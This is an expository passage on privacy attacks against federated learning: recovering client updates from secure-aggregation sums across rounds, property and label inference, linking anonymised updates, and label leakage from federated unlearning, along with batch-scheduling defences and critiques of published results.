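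### Separating clients from their sums

Secure aggregation hides a client's update within the sum for one round, but the aggregator can compare sums from rounds with different participants. Ali and colleagues illustrate this in *Securing Secure Aggregation* with three clients that take part in pairs. Suppose three hospitals have the same data and gradients as in the earlier masking example, and the gradients don't change between rounds.

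| Round | Hospitals taking part | Sum for the tumour class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 0 |
| 2 | B and C | 0 |
| 3 | A and C | 2 |

Adding the sums from rounds 1 and 3 and subtracting the sum from round 2 gives twice hospital A's gradient, so A's gradient is 1, B's is −1 and C's is 1. Each gradient is 1 minus the number of tumour scans, so B has two tumour scans and A and C have none. The aggregator can work this out without seeing any individual update. If all three hospitals had joined every round, it could not have separated their gradients in this way.

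With $N$ clients, the aggregator needs at least $N$ rounds to solve for every client's update. So and colleagues simulated 120 clients, with 12 chosen at random in each round, and found that the individual updates became recoverable after about 120 rounds, when each client had taken part only about 12 times. They also proved that when each round includes a fixed share of the clients, the probability of full recovery after $N$ rounds approaches 1 exponentially fast as $N$ grows.

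These results assume that a client's update stays the same, which is closest to true late in training. According to So and colleagues, this is the worst case, because changing updates add unknowns. But they report that secure aggregation still leaked extensive information about the training data in tests where the updates changed.

*Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) deals with changing updates by treating the changes as random variation around each client's average. It also avoids recovering whole updates. Its attack tries to find out which clients hold a particular record, and proceeds as follows:

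1. For each round, the server uses public data to simulate updates with and without the target record, and trains a logistic regression to tell them apart.
2. The regression gives each update a score, which is a weighted sum of its entries. The score of a sum of updates is therefore the sum of the clients' scores.
3. The server calculates the score of each round's sum and uses the participation records to estimate every client's average score.
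4. It looks for the set of clients with the record that best explains the scores, given how simulated scores vary in each round. Later rounds count for less, because the scores with and without the record overlap more as training continues.

The experiments ran for 300 rounds with 50 clients, ten of which took part in each round. Five of the 50 clients held the target record. The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged clients that had the record) and recall (the share of clients with the record that the attack flagged). Flagging every client would score 18%. The attack's best score was 86% on handwritten digits and 79% on clothing images when each client held 20 images. The attack needed roughly 100 rounds, or twice the number of clients.

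Twenty images is very little data. The attack became less accurate when clients had more, because each record then had less effect on the update. Separation also became harder with more clients. When the server separated whole updates to find clients that were sabotaging the model, its F1 score fell from 100% with 50 clients to 21% with 200. Separating only the scores was less sensitive to the number of clients.

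The study tested membership and sabotage, not labels. But label counts may suit this kind of attack well, because a client that uses all its data has the same counts in every round even though its update changes. An aggregator could use public data to estimate the total counts behind each sum, then work out each client's counts from those totals. In the hospital example, the totals would be two, two and zero tumour scans, which again gives two for hospital B. The estimated totals would have to be fairly accurate, because any error would carry over to the clients' counts.

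### Clients that always join together

So and colleagues propose a schedule that prevents this separation. The server divides the clients into batches of $T$ members, who either all join a round or all stay out. The server can learn only the sum for a batch, however many rounds it observes. For example, with eight clients in four pairs and four clients per round, six groups of participants are possible, and none separates a pair.

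The drawback is that one unavailable phone keeps its whole batch out of the round. The table shows the effect with 120 clients and 12 per round. The last column uses So and colleagues' formula with a 30% chance that each client is unavailable.

| Clients per batch | Possible groups of participants | Rounds that can go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (random selection) | About $10^{16}$ | Nearly all |
| 3 | About 91,000 | Nearly all |
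| 4 | 4,060 | 99% |
| 6 | 190 | 70% |
| 12 | 10 | 13% |

In tests on CIFAR-100, where clients were unavailable 10% to 50% of the time, batches of three or four let almost as many clients take part as random selection did. When clients had similar data, models trained with batches of three to six were about as accurate as those trained with random selection. With batches of 12, training was slower and accuracy was lowest.

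The server still learns each batch's total, so a batch of three offers only limited protection for labels.

### Linking updates without names

An anonymising network could hide which client sent each update, which should also stop an aggregator from combining a client's updates across rounds. Akarma and colleagues tested whether updates can still identify their senders. As a stand-in for vehicle data, they used phone motion-sensor recordings of six activities, such as walking. Ten clients with uneven shares of the activities trained for 20 rounds, with five local epochs per round.

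The server trained classifiers to recognise the clients, using the updates from the first eight rounds and the identity of each sender. It then identified the senders in rounds 9 to 20 with almost 100% accuracy, compared with 10% for a random guess. Even logistic regression reached this accuracy, so the clients' updates must have been very easy to tell apart.

Uneven labels probably helped the attack link each client's updates. A client that mostly records walking pulls the output layer in much the same direction every round, so its label mix makes its updates recognizable. Clients with the most unusual labels may therefore be the easiest to link, and an attacker also has the most to learn from their updates. When all clients had similar data, the attack still beat random guessing in early rounds.

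This attack applies to a system that starts hiding names partway through training. If the server never knew the names, it could at most group updates that seem to come from the same client and combine the evidence within each group. It would need other information to identify each client. Telling apart thousands of phones would also be much harder than telling apart ten clients.

Akarma and colleagues report that clipping alone cut the attack's accuracy from nearly 100% to 12.7%, while the model was still 94.4% accurate. They say this happened because clipping removes differences in the updates' lengths. But their attack rescales every update to the same length before classifying it, so the attack could not have used those differences. Clipping also leaves an update's direction unchanged, so the result needs another explanation. It would be unwise to rely on clipping until someone finds one.

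Their results for smaller groups raise a similar doubt. When they split clients into groups of two, three or five and gave each group its own model, the attack identified the sender with 50%, 33% and 20% accuracy, the same as random guessing within a group. Yet the same kinds of classifier could tell all ten clients apart when the clients shared one model.

### Updates that delete data

A client may also send updates after asking the federation to forget some of its data, which is called federated unlearning. The simplest method is to retrain the model without the deleted records, but this is slow, so many systems adjust the existing model instead. With either method, removing the records changes the model, and that change can reveal their labels.

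Suppose a hospital computes its gradient on the same model before and after deleting one scan. Each gradient is an average over the hospital's scans, and the aggregator knows the number of scans each time, so it can turn the averages into sums. Subtracting one sum from the other cancels out the remaining scans, which would normally make the deleted scan's label hard to find, and leaves only the deleted scan's gradient. The sign rule for a single record then gives its label.

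Real unlearning usually takes several steps, so the attacker sees the accumulated change to the model. *Label Inference Attacks Against Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called ULIA that uses this change to infer the labels of the deleted data. When clients had similar data, ULIA was right every time if the deletion covered a whole class or a whole client. Its success rate ranged from 62.3% to 93% when a user deleted only 1% of their data.

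The perfect scores may be less impressive than they look. If a model forgets a whole class, anyone with a few public examples could probably identify that class by checking what the model no longer recognises. And if all clients have similar labels, an attacker can roughly guess a departing client's labels without seeing any change to the model.

The result for small deletions is more worrying, because people may delete the records they consider most sensitive. A patient's request to remove one diagnosis could draw attention to that diagnosis, even if the hospital's earlier updates had hidden it among thousands of others.
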